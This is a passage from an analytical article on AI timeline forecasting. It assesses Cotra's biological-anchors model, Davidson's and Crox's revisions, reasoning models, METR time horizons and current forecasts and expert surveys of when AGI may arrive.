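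The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the huge data centres of the following years. She did not account for companies also running their chips for longer on each model. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the remaining error, measured in orders of magnitude. Over six years, the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

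Cotra had reduced the gain of about 1.7-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers. Had she kept their figure, effective compute in her model would still have grown only about 4.7-fold a year, so most of the error came from relying on image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that matching an old image classifier was an easy target with little room for improvement, while the hardest tasks for new models left much more. Epoch's threefold figure is uncertain, so the true error could be smaller or larger.

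Tom Davidson developed the successor model in a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He also modelled a feedback loop that Cotra had left out. As AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, both improve faster, which produces better AI.

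Davidson estimated that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods, a figure he based mostly on Cotra's anchors. With his preferred settings, his model gave a date of about 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives his median as 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's.

According to Astral Codex Ten, putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model moves the date to 2030. Crox actually made two changes to get there:

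- With Epoch's growth rates alone, full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034.
- With a lower compute requirement alone, it moved to 2032.
- With both, it moved to late 2028.

He then ran three scenarios with different assumptions about how growth would continue and how hard the remaining tasks would be. The scenarios gave dates of 2026, 2027 or 2028, and 2035, with a mean of about 2030.

Crox based the lower requirement on existing AI systems, not on biology. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about a million times more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox put full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a five-thousandth of Davidson's figure.

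The 2.5% is a guess. Crox supported it with interviews and with tests in which the systems did about as well as human researchers given four hours. He considered anything from 1 to 10% plausible. In his fastest scenario, which used 10%, AI automated every task by the end of 2026, but nothing like that had happened by October.

### Whether the brain anchor was right

Crox's correction to the growth rates moved the date in Davidson's model only to 2034. The rest of the move towards 2030 came from Crox's other change, which replaced a requirement based on brains with one based on what AI could already do. These results support a narrower conclusion than Astral Codex Ten's claim that Cotra had nearly everything right and one bad input made the date wrong.

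Critics of the retrospective made a similar point in 2026. They argued that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part, that Cotra had got it badly wrong, and that later forecasters had kept her framework while discarding her anchors. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, so the result barely changes if a forecaster keeps only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. But two extreme guesses can cancel out around any middle value, so this is no evidence that the middle one is right.

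Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised Cotra's framework, recalls replacing the values in her spreadsheet with his own estimates and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions and that he uses such models to refine them.

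A date around 2030 reveals little about the anchors, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10^23 FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 took, and effective compute then grew at a constant rate. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Year at 3.6 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
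| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later because she assumed that spending would grow more slowly after 2025 and capped the gains from algorithms. The last few dates in the right-hand column are probably too early, since spending can't keep rising at this pace. But the pattern doesn't depend on those details. At the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by only about three years. The short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by ten orders of magnitude in compute, but their dates are nine years apart.

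If AGI arrived in 2031, the date would almost perfectly match the estimate based on a medium-horizon brain. It would match the genome-based estimate nearly as well and miss an estimate based on counting worms by six years. That would support Cotra's decision to compare a growing supply of effective compute with a very large requirement, but it would do little to show that the brain was the right source for that requirement.

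Because AGI has not arrived, the retrospective also tests one forecast against others. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many people currently expect, but some of them use the same growth figures.

### Reasoning models

The critics of 2026 also disputed Alexander's claim that progress had followed the pattern Cotra assumed. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times their predecessor's. The critics attributed much of the recent improvement to training models to reason at length, and saw this as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind.

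Astral Codex Ten agrees that the trend changed in 2024 but considers the effect too small to matter across a dozen orders of magnitude. Others point out that long reasoning quickly becomes expensive and sometimes costs more than paying a person, which limits how far it can replace training. They also argue that part of the gain was a one-off, because developers started from almost no training of this kind.

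Reasoning complicates Cotra's calculation, which tests whether somebody can afford a fixed amount of training compute. If a model can make up for less training by thinking for longer, the amount required depends on what the user will pay for each task. Davidson's report discusses this tradeoff between training compute and running compute. It is harder to settle whether the change counts as a new paradigm, because neither Yudkowsky nor Cotra had said in advance how large a break would have to be, and forecasters can describe almost any improvement as algorithmic progress in hindsight.

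### Brain figures and the systems of 2026

The largest published estimate for a single training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times Cotra's unadjusted lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's estimate assumes Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The ratio would be 5 if the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s and 50,000 if it runs at 10^13.

Companies have probably also passed 10^28 FLOP, Cotra's raised median for the lifetime anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Yet economic growth is nowhere near 30% a year, her threshold for transformative AI. This is evidence against the lower half of the lifetime anchor's distribution, but it hardly affects her overall forecast because she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. Reaching the short-horizon anchor's median would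 still take about a hundred times more compute.

Patel roughly estimates that the largest current models have 5 trillion parameters. If such a model uses each parameter once per token, running it takes about 10^13 FLOP per token, or 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s at a person's reading speed of about four words a second. That is 1/25 of Carlsmith's figure for the brain and 1/250 of the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra assumed for a transformative model. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would make the difference larger.

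These systems can do much skilled work. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts this time horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that fails half the time is far from replacing the person, and tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring are easier to hand over to a model than most jobs.

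A system can match skilled people on some long tasks with much less computation per second than the brain is thought to do. Yudkowsky would expect this, and so would Carlsmith, who meant his figure as an amount of computation sufficient for human-level performance, not necessarily the minimum. Models still lack some abilities, such as learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience, and the comparison doesn't show whether those abilities require more computation or a different method.

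METR measures the length of a task that a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs in training before it can tell whether a change helped. The two are easy to confuse. Astral Codex Ten argues that models have passed tasks lasting seconds without becoming AGI, and that this rules out Cotra's anchor with a horizon of seconds. But that anchor concerns a brain-sized model trained on quick feedback, and nobody has yet used the compute it requires.

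The results may even support that anchor. Language models receive immediate feedback during most of their initial training, yet they can carry out work lasting hours. Cotra had thought this kind of transfer possible. Later training on whole tasks also contributes to this ability, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### What forecasters use now

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cotra moved her original median date earlier, to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations, and less to events. Astral Codex Ten suggests that her expected date is now even earlier, but gives no figure.

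Many of her successors still base their forecasts on effective compute, but they estimate how much is needed from measurements of AI instead of the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, and then when it will be much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. The project counts coding as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to code. It estimates the effective compute this will take from METR's time horizons.

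A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Models would reach a working month in about ten months at the faster rate and about 22 months at the slower one. They would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months at the faster rate and nearly four years at the slower one.

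The forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon is enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself, though the equivalent on METR's scale could be very different. This guess plays the same role as a biological anchor and is open to some of the same objections. But researchers can test models on longer tasks to see whether the trend holds, whereas no test of an AI model could have corrected Cotra's estimate for evolution.

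Capability indices use a wider range of tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. In November 2026, Epoch adopted a Bayesian method for calculating the index, which gives a better-justified measure of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The index helps show whether progress has sped up, but no score on it naturally corresponds to a human worker, so anyone who wants to derive a date from it must first choose a score.

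Forecasters also estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, because a large effect would make past trends a poor guide. In December 2025, AI Futures Project forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Its August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier.

Current forecasts differ by decades. Astral Codex Ten describes a discussion ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. In July 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032, about twenty years earlier than the 2022 figure, although the two may come from differently worded questions.

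Surveyed experts are more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Both dates are slightly earlier than Cotra's original median. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.
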